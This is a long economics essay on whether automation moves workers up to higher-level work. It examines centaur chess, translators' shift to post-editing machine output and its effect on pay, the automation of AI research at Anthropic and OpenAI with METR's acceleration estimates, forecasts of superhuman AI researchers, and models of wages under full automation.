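Kasparov took from freestyle chess the general lesson that people should look for ways to combine human and machine skills, as he said in an interview with Holodny (2017), *Artificial intelligence and the interplay between machine learning and humans*. He described humanity's future role as making sure that machines' calculating power is used for our benefit. The economist Tyler Cowen had also treated human-machine chess teams as a guide to the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*.

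In a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the pseudonymous writer Gwern called this "very irresponsible". Gwern argued that engines would obviously keep improving and that people would soon become a liability to them. Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

A decade is at the low end of estimates for how long a person could improve on a chess engine. The last of the large freestyle tournaments came eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, and teams of people and engines still seemed to have an advantage there. Twenty years after Deep Blue, Edwards was finding moves that engines missed. But the person's advantage was already modest in 2008, and nobody has shown convincingly that it still exists.

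One reader replied that chess is a poor guide to other human activities because the players have limited options and can both see everything. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalized from it either. That criticism is fair, especially of Kasparov, who had pointed out in 2010 that chess is a "100 percent information game" and therefore directly exposed to computing power.

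Chess differs from other work in ways that mostly suggest people will be able to improve on machines for longer there. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. An accountant's advice to a client can't be scored that way, and its effects may take years to appear. This is a reason to expect machines to improve more slowly at such work, but they may still catch up. Chess tests only one of the two kinds of judgment, assessing what is right, and the person's advantage in it shrank as the engines improved.

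### Why people still play

Human chess has survived all this very well. FIDE (2026), the game's world federation, reports that Magnus Carlsen won its first official Freestyle World Championship, where "freestyle" refers to a shuffled starting position, not to the use of engines. ChessBase (2025) reports that the chess event at the 2025 Esports World Cup was worth $1.5 million. The New Atlantis describes an earlier November when the chess world followed Carlsen's title match in London while stronger players, all computers, competed online.

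Engines have also helped people play better. Kasparov notes that Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and that younger players, helped by databases and strong computer opponents at home, had broken it twenty more times by 2010. Correspondence chess still attracts amateurs. The number of players starting the preliminary round of its world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although the federation found only 15 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, instead of the usual 17.

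This demand exists because spectators want to watch people compete, so a stronger engine is no substitute for Carlsen. The move-up argument relies on a different source of demand. The owner of a building firm, for example, wants the accounts to be right and has little reason to care whether a person or a machine found the mistakes.

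## Translation: from translating to correcting machine output

Most people who buy a translation want a text they can use, whether a person or a machine produced it. Machines now write many of the first drafts and translators review them, which seems to fit the move-up argument. But reviewing often pays less than translating did, and some clients have started to skip the review.

### From a blank page to raw output

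A translator who works from scratch writes her own version of the text, usually with a program that suggests sentences from earlier translations. In post-editing, a machine translates the whole text and she corrects it. In the newest arrangement, the client publishes the machine's output after a light review or none.

All three are still in use. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports figures from a Chinese industry study that Peng Tianyang, head of a Beijing translation school, presented in June. Machines alone now complete nearly 30 percent of translation tasks in China, and about 40 percent go through post-editing.

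A post-editor usually gets her work from an agency that finds clients and hires freelancers. She compares each source sentence with the machine's version, corrects mistakes in meaning, checks names and technical terms, and makes the style consistent. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes ISO 18587, the international standard for this work, under which full post-editing should produce a result comparable to human translation. The reader argues that rates should therefore depend on the quality the client expects, not on how the translation was produced.

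### What a lower word rate does to hourly pay

Agencies pay by the word or, for subtitles, by the minute of video. They expect post-editing to be faster, so they pay less for it. For *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the Financial Times interviewed translators including Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech. One large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal and financial texts said agencies in her field had roughly halved their per-word rates.

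The table shows how halving the per-word rate affects a translator who writes 300 words an hour from scratch. The speeds are invented. The rates fall within the ranges given in a Boing Boing article, $0.15 to $0.30 a word for human translation and $0.05 to $0.15 for post-editing. Hult (2026) reposted the article as *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"*.

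| Work | Rate per word | Words per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | $0.20 | 300 | $60 |
| Post-editing at the same speed | $0.10 | 300 | $30 |
| Post-editing 1.5 times as fast | $0.10 | 450 | $45 |
| Post-editing twice as fast | $0.10 | 600 | $60 |
| Post-editing three times as fast | $0.10 | 900 | $90 |

She has to work twice as fast to earn what she did before. With a 30 percent discount she would have to work 1.43 times as fast, and Čermoch 3.3 times. With a good draft of a routine manual, a translator might work that fast and even earn more than before. But a careful post-editor can work only as fast as she can read and compare two texts. Beyond that speed, she can raise her hourly pay only by checking less.

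Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work." Others described the strain of working faster while trying to catch every error. These accounts come from people who object to the rates, and they don't measure speed, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how long it takes.

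Post-editing is discounted because it takes less time, but also because the client can publish the draft as it is. The most a post-editor can charge is therefore the value of her corrections. Suppose a good translation of a product page is worth $200 to a shop. Correcting a raw draft worth $20 adds $180, but correcting a better machine's draft worth $170 adds only $30, even if she spends just as long reading it.

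This differs from the O-ring model, in which a product is worth little if someone does the last human task badly, so better machines can raise the value of that task. Checking the translation matters that much for a leaflet that gives the dose of a drug, since one wrong number could make the leaflet dangerous, but it matters much less for a hotel review.

### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

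In the best-known study of translators' employment, Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. They looked at whether translator employment grew more slowly where adoption of Google Translate was higher, using local interest in it as their measure of adoption.

Frey estimates in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Coconote's lecture notes, *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), put the underlying effect at 0.7 percentage points less employment growth for each 1 percent increase in use. Translator employment would therefore have grown by 3.5 points less in a place where use rose by 5 percent more than elsewhere.

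Places that adopted Google Translate might have differed in other ways that also affected translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, which uses only the differences in adoption caused by something unrelated to translators' job prospects. They also ran placebo tests, checking for the same pattern where machine translation could not have caused it.

These findings are somewhat uncertain, partly because interest in an app is an imperfect measure of how much people use it. Many translators also work online for clients in other cities, so a translator in Ohio can lose work when clients in New York use machine translation, and a comparison between places would miss that loss. The figure of 28,000 depends on an estimate of how many jobs there would otherwise have been. The data end in 2023, too early to show much about the effects of ChatGPT and its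 successors.

Frey notes that the US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a rise of 10 percent, while US consumer prices rose by about 18 percent. Unless the figures already allow for inflation, the industry shrank in real terms, so they don't show that cheaper translation brought in enough new business to make up for its lower price.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of Google Translate's staggered introduction across language pairs, which found 13 to 20 percent fewer transactions for routine translations on freelance websites. Prices changed little, so translators lost income mainly because they got fewer jobs. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs translators accepted on one platform fell by 9.0 percent relative to freelancers in construction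 design. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

### What official figures and surveys add

US forecasters expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026, according to the trade publication Slator. The number reached 78,300 in 2023. By 2025 it had fallen to 73,900, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The bureau now expects growth of only 2 percent over the next decade.

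Freelancers seem to account for nearly all of the recent fall. Slator puts the self-employed share in 2023 at 32 percent (about 25,000 people), and the bureau puts it at 28 percent in 2025 (about 21,000). The number of employees stayed at roughly 53,000. The official figures combine interpreters with translators, so steady demand for interpreting could be hiding a steeper fall in written translation.

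Employees' pay has held up better than the freelance rates. The median was $60,170 in 2025, 18 percent above the median for all US jobs, though up only 0.4 percent from the year before. The Financial Times says translators' typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true if the newspaper compared translators' pay with the mean, which very high earners pull well above the median.

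The official pay figures leave out the self-employed, so information about their income comes mostly from surveys. Frey cites one from 2024 in which more than 75 percent of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their income. The annual European Language Industry Survey covers freelancers, agencies, translation departments and students. *Most Profitable Languages for Translators in 2026*, a blog post by the translation agency BeTranslated, reports that in the survey's 2025 edition about 42 percent of independent translators relied on post-editing as a core activity. It also reports that 54 percent of language companies expected further pressure on prices and 39 percent reported less outsourcing, which many freelancers rely on for work.

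Respondents to the European survey select themselves. The European Commission's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025) invited anyone in the field to share their "expectations and concerns." Translators with strong complaints may be more likely to answer, while those who have already left the profession are less likely to see the invitation. The percentages therefore show that the complaints are common, but they are not precise estimates.

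### Inside the European Commission

Permanent staff at a large institution are in a stronger position than freelancers. The European Commission's translation service produced 2,499,000 pages in 2025, according to the Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026). Its staff fell from 1,944 in 2024, the figure given in the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), to 1,895 in 2025. The share who were language experts also fell, from 70 to 68 percent, so their number dropped by about 5 percent, from roughly 1,360 to 1,290. Budgets or retirements could explain a change of that size in a single year.

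The Commission's machine translation system, eTranslation, has grown much faster. It processed 19 million pages in 2017 and 890 million in 2025, about 356 times as many as the translation service produced that year. People use the raw output to get the gist of a document, and the Commission's translators can use it as a first draft. The key figures do not include the share of the service's pages that began as machine output.

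The European Commission calls machine output an "optional resource" for its translators, so a staff translator who finds a draft misleading can ignore it and start again. A freelancer who has accepted a post-editing job at half the rate loses money if she starts again.

### Machines that mark and correct translations

Translators will still be needed as reviewers only if they are better than machines at finding and fixing errors. Some of the best evidence comes from WMT, the annual machine translation conference. Its organizers have experts mark the errors in translations by competing systems and in at least one professional translation, known as the human reference.

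*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the human reference translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs it examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. In 2024, the human reference ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Experts found errors in 19 to 87 percent of the human segments, depending on the language pair. That range partly reflects how thoroughly they checked, since one reference with errors in 86 percent of its segments still ranked first.

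These rankings compare machines with specific translators and texts, and an excellent specialist might have done better. But post-editing is useful only if an ordinary professional can improve on the machine's output, and in 2024 many systems made fewer or less serious errors than the professionals did. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, chose harder texts for the following year's contest.

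The conference also tests whether machines can review translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks for reviewing software: scoring a translation, marking the wrong words, and correcting them. In the paper's example, a system has translated the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" Together, the three tasks cover most of what a post-editor does.

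The software was best at the first task when it only had to rank whole translation systems. It was worse at scoring individual passages, and the errors it marked differed greatly from those people marked. It could improve translations, but it tended to change more than necessary. These results probably understate what reviewing software can do now, because they are from 2025 and include entries built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are far behind today's best models.

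Software that reviews translations can reduce the demand for post-editors well before it reviews as well as they do. Suppose a translation has 1,000 sentences, 100 of which contain serious errors, and the software flags 200 sentences that include 80 of the errors. An agency could pay a post-editor to read only those 200. She would read 80 percent fewer sentences, and if she fixed every error in them, 20 serious errors would remain. For many texts, clients would accept that. Hospitals are considering a similar arrangement, in which AI would clear the chest X-rays it classifies as normal.

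The errors that go unnoticed may be the important ones. In *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, Colliander (2026) reports that experts warn that errors are harder to find the more natural a translation sounds. Wrong names, for example, are hard to spot because the sentence still reads well. Kim and colleagues tested five common programs that score a translation by comparing it with a human reference. When they replaced a name in the reference with a wrong one, such as a little-known painter's with Picasso's, the programs often gave the same translation a higher score. This happened in 23 percent of cases with the best program and 98 percent with the worst.

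WMT has changed how it makes the references. It says any references for the 2026 contest will be machine translations that people have post-edited, that software has selected and reviewed, or both.

### Where people still translate

The total amount of translation has grown enormously. Google Translate now translates about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. Translating that much at 300 words an hour would take about 22 million people working full time, more than three times the 6.9 million who work in translation in China. Nobody would have paid people to translate most of those words. Demand rose as the price fell, as expected under the move-up argument, but machines did nearly all of the additional work.

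Demand for people has held up best where mistakes are serious or someone has to be present. In the Chinese study, 73 percent of buyers wanted in-person interpreting and 60 percent wanted written translation, compared with 52.4 percent who wanted AI translation. The industry's output still shrank in 2025, although Peng noted that the statistics exclude technology companies that sell AI translation. Peng also said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation, but a publisher could still pay for post-editing instead of a full human translation.

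A 38-year-old owner of a Chinese translation company, whom Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下* (2026) calls Anna, has done well by specializing in medicine. She can charge direct clients 8,000 yuan for a day of high-level interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017. Prices for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, though the earlier prices were for high-end work and the later ones are general, so the true fall may be smaller. But AI subtitles have also taken some of the smaller interpreting events, and orders are down by at least a fifth.

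In the United States, most states require certification for court interpreters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects continued demand from the military and for sign language interpreters. It also argues that many translation jobs cannot be fully automated because computers usually still translate less well than people. The WMT results suggest that this argument is out of date for some common language pairs, but they do not cover courtrooms or hospitals.

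### Higher-level work with less control

Post-editing is higher-level work in the sense that reviewing a task ranks above doing it, but it doesn't necessarily require more expertise. The Financial Times argues that AI took over the creative part of translation, deciding how to convey a meaning in another language, and left people with routine corrections. Many experienced translators refuse post-editing jobs, and less skilled people take their place. Computers similarly took over the more expert part of the job for the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied, but unlike the clerks, translators have also lost work overall.

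Rawson's experience suggests a different problem. If thorough post-editing is harder than translating, the work still requires expertise, but agencies don't pay for that expertise. This may be because clients can't tell a thorough review from a quick one, since a translator who spends an hour confirming that a draft is right returns almost the same text as one who barely looked.

Translators who can choose when to use AI view it more favorably. Participants in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) found uses for the tools mainly where they had that choice. When an agency required them to post-edit, they went from being responsible for a whole text to "fixing" pieces of it without context. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that on some platforms, software also assigns the jobs and evaluates the results. The review adds that jobs in language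 technology are doing well and that clients at the top of the market still want excellent translators.

Some translators have moved up to work that requires more skill, pays better and gives them more control, by specializing, finding their own clients or helping to build the translation systems. Many others have only moved to a later step in the process, reviewing machine output, and they may not keep that work for long. The Financial Times reports that more companies are beginning to drop post-editing because they are satisfied with the unedited translations.

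## AI research: which parts of the work people still do

Like translators, the engineers who build AI systems now spend much of their time reviewing what a machine has written. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

Writing code is the lowest level of AI research. Above it, researchers run experiments, design them, choose the questions, judge the results and set priorities. As AI took over the coding at Anthropic and OpenAI, people there have concentrated on these higher levels, as we would expect if automation moves people up. But AI began doing some of the higher-level work within months. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, which sell the systems they describe.

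### Writing code

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and thought it made them 50 percent more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept strategy and the design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organization.

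Many of the engineers said this boundary keeps shifting, and Anthropic's usage data supports them. In six months, the share of use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that went to designing and planning code rose from 1 to 10 percent. AI was starting to do design work as the engineers were moving up to it.

The survey also supports the claim that people do more work when it becomes cheaper. Staff estimated that 27 percent of what they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done. Much of this was small tools, documentation and exploratory projects that nobody would have paid a person to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were later shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

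Outside Anthropic, people still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

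Planning well required some knowledge of the subject, but not a great deal. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for intermediate through expert users. A programming background mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. If these figures are right, many more people can direct a coding agent than could write the code, which is good for access to the work but bad for the pay of those who used to do it. Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the ratings are approximate.

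### Why self-reports are weak evidence

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

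The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. Newer data from METR (2026) suggest a speed-up, but the estimate is hard to interpret. Many programmers no longer want to work without AI, so the tasks where it helps most tend to be left out of the comparison.

The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters because many claims about AI research rely on what staff report. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size and how the questions were framed, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

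### Running and designing experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern." Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, that would be $1.75 million per researcher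 over 250 working days.

These figures measure activity. OpenAI itself expects research as a whole to speed up less, because it has many possible bottlenecks.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general request, and a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

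To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. People might have rated some tasks differently, but such errors could explain the rise only if they changed greatly between February and August.

The 26 percent may also not include the most important work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn and found, according to Globaia's summary, that AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life."

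AI is much better than people at some experimental work that has a clear score. On one optimization task, where a skilled person typically achieves a fourfold speed-up, the best result from Anthropic's models rose from threefold to 52-fold in a year. But somebody had already decided what to optimize and how to measure it.

### Research taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Many of them expect it to be the part of their work that lasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, argues that people still provide the goal of a piece of work but no longer have to provide the method. It names research taste as one of the things AI still finds hardest. (Another is alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

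Much of research taste is what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call prediction, such as foreseeing whether a change to the training method will help. Researchers can test these predictions because someone eventually runs the experiment.

Anthropic has compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at points in real research sessions where they had to decide what to do next. Claude's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time by April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing a research programme, and its results arrive sooner, but it is the kind of decision that the engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they were keeping for themselves.

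*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports a larger experiment on predictions about whole ideas. A language model had to predict which of two competing methods from conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods, let it search for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

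| Test | Who predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,585 pairs | Trained model | 77% |
| All 1,585 pairs | Untrained leading models, such as o3 | about 50% |
| Pairs about language processing | Trained model | 64.4% |
| Pairs about language processing | Human experts | 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | Trained model | 63.6% |

The 25 experts did no better than chance, but this doesn't show that researchers lack taste. Someone had already thought every method worth testing, so the experts got no credit for recognizing hopeless ideas. They also judged from short descriptions, whereas a researcher at a laboratory knows how similar changes have worked on the company's own models.

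The untrained models did no better than the experts. To do better, models needed practice on thousands of known results, as did the chess "manager" that learned from finished games which partner to trust. A large AI company could use its records of a great many experiments, including unpublished failures, in the same way. A person might need a whole career to see as many outcomes.

AI can also reduce the need for taste, the ability to pick good ideas in advance, by making ideas much easier to try. One Anthropic researcher, who ran many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to a problem, compared it to having a million horses instead of a faster car. But experiments on large models use a great deal of compute, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a person or an AI still has to be good at choosing which large experiments to run.

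### Choosing questions and setting priorities

OpenAI says its people still do the highest-level work, which includes setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Choosing which results to pursue is partly a matter of prediction. Deciding whether to release a system also depends on what the company wants and which risks it will accept, so better predictions alone cannot settle it.

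In an essay that Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without being able to do either. He adds that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they may value a new concept more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe works better, and they can make a lot of progress by testing known ideas in new combinations.

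Patel is probably right that most useful questions in AI research are less profound than Ord's examples. The analogy with mathematics is weaker for checking answers. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively and with little compute, but testing whether a training method works at full scale can take weeks and a large share of a company's compute.

A company needs only a few people to set its priorities. The argument that automation moves people up to higher-level work therefore depends on the jobs between routine tasks and setting priorities, such as designing experiments and judging results, where AI has advanced quickly.

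### Why one slow step limits the whole

People who do a small part of the work can still determine how fast it goes. Suppose AI can take over 90 days of the work in a 100-day research project. A person still needs 10 days for the rest, which has to be done before or after AI's part.

| Speed of AI on its part | AI's part | Person's part | Total | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days | 1 |
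| 10 times as fast | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days | 5.3 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.9 days | 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2 |
| Instantaneous | 0 days | 10 days | 10 days | 10 |

If a tenth of the original time on a project stays human, the project can speed up at most tenfold, however fast AI becomes. The limit is 1 divided by the share of the original time that stays human. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about running programs on many processors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

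The real speed-up can be much smaller than the limit, because AI's output can create more work for people. If reviewing the extra code increases the person's work from 10 days to 30, the maximum speed-up falls from 10 times to 3.3 times. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica article about a study in which this seems to have happened. Coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review offset the gains.

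The limit applies only to the time one project takes, so a company with enough reviewers can run many projects at once. It also assumes that the reviewer works at the same speed as before. If AI helps the reviewer finish in 5 days, the limit doubles to 20.

The same arithmetic supports Imas's point that firms gain most from automating the last human task. Saving one day of the person's time shortens the project by 1 percent at the start, but by 10 percent once all the other work takes no time.

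### Evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic

The best outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

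The main measure, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

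A doubling of progress would mean that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
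2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months might therefore take about 10 times as much labour.

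Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But staff reports have been wrong before, and the calculation depends heavily on its starting point. If overall progress had sped up by only 1.4 times, the first two steps would require about 3 times as much labour instead of 4 to 9.

If researchers are really getting ten times as much done, Amdahl's law implies that the tasks they still do at their old speed took up at most a tenth of their time before AI. That is hard to reconcile with how much reviewing, designing and judging they still seem to do, unless AI has sped up those tasks too. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the gain in labour far below tenfold, at about 1.55 times. Either AI's contribution grew enormously in half a year, or one of the estimates is badly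 wrong.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models and also found rapid improvement in the skills AI research requires. They warn that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### Forecasts

METR's estimate led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027," forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, gave even odds in August 2026 that it would arrive before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its contributors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments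 deliberately slowed development.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Eighty percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. They then estimated a new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of productivity gains gave mid-2028.

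These methods rely heavily on about a year of data from one company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The group doubts the old model because it gave this result such a low probability, but that is also a reason to wonder whether METR's estimate is too high. The group's dates have moved a lot before. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

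Patel changed his mind mainly for a different reason, AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) describes a debate in which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI research will soon become self-reinforcing and produce systems better than any human expert. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a related forecast that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in May.

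| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Fully train its own successor | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% likely before 2028 |
| Patel | Match the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
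| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Surpass every human expert after an intelligence explosion | More than 50% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | Surpass every human expert after an intelligence explosion | About 20% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | Median estimate of 2040 |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the milestones differ. A company could automate its research well before AI could do every other job, and people might still have to decide what Clark's successor model should be like. But Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event. Who is right depends partly on how far more labour can make up for limited compute. In Cotra's simple model, a hundred times as much labour makes discovery ten times as fast, with no upper limit on the speedup. If instead nobody can shorten the experiments, they limit the whole process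 as a slow human reviewer does, and additional AI researchers would mostly wait for results.

Amodei has said that the period of human-machine teams in software may be brief. In chess, that period lasted at least a decade. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI researchers will have worked with capable agents for only two or three years by the time the agents can do the research without them. Erdil's median estimate implies about fifteen years.

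## Wages when every task can be automated

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do all work. People in banks, hospitals and AI companies have so far kept some tasks because machines did them badly or not at all. That reason disappears once AI can do every task at every level. Economists who have modelled this situation find that people could still have jobs, but their pay would depend on the cost of the compute that could replace them.

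### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reason for expecting people to have work even when AI can do every task is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A country that is worse than others at making everything can still gain from trade by making the goods in which its disadvantage is smallest. Similarly, compute used for one task can't be used for another at the same time, so it may be more profitable to leave some tasks to people.

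Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports an hour or check 20 sets of accounts. The bookkeeper at the building firm can write one report an hour or check one set of accounts. If a report sells for $4, an employer gives up five reports, worth $20, each time the AI checks a set of accounts. The employer would therefore pay the bookkeeper up to $20 an hour to check accounts, although the AI is 20 times as fast.

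Now the AI improves and can check 80 sets of accounts an hour. Checking one set takes AI time that could otherwise produce only $5 worth of reports, so nobody will pay her more than $5 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in accounts, which guarantees that she can do something useful but sets no minimum on what she earns. If $5 is below the legal minimum wage, or less than she needs to live on, she may not have a job at all.

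### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo's earlier model with Acemoglu assumed that only people could do the newest tasks. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops that assumption. He supposes that the economy has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work, the amount the economy gets done is:

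X = L + Q/α

L is the human labour that goes into the work, Q is the compute, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 5, 10 hours of labour and 100 units of compute together do as much work as 30 hours of labour. Restrepo assumes that, in the long run, α settles at a final value for every kind of work and total compute grows without limit.

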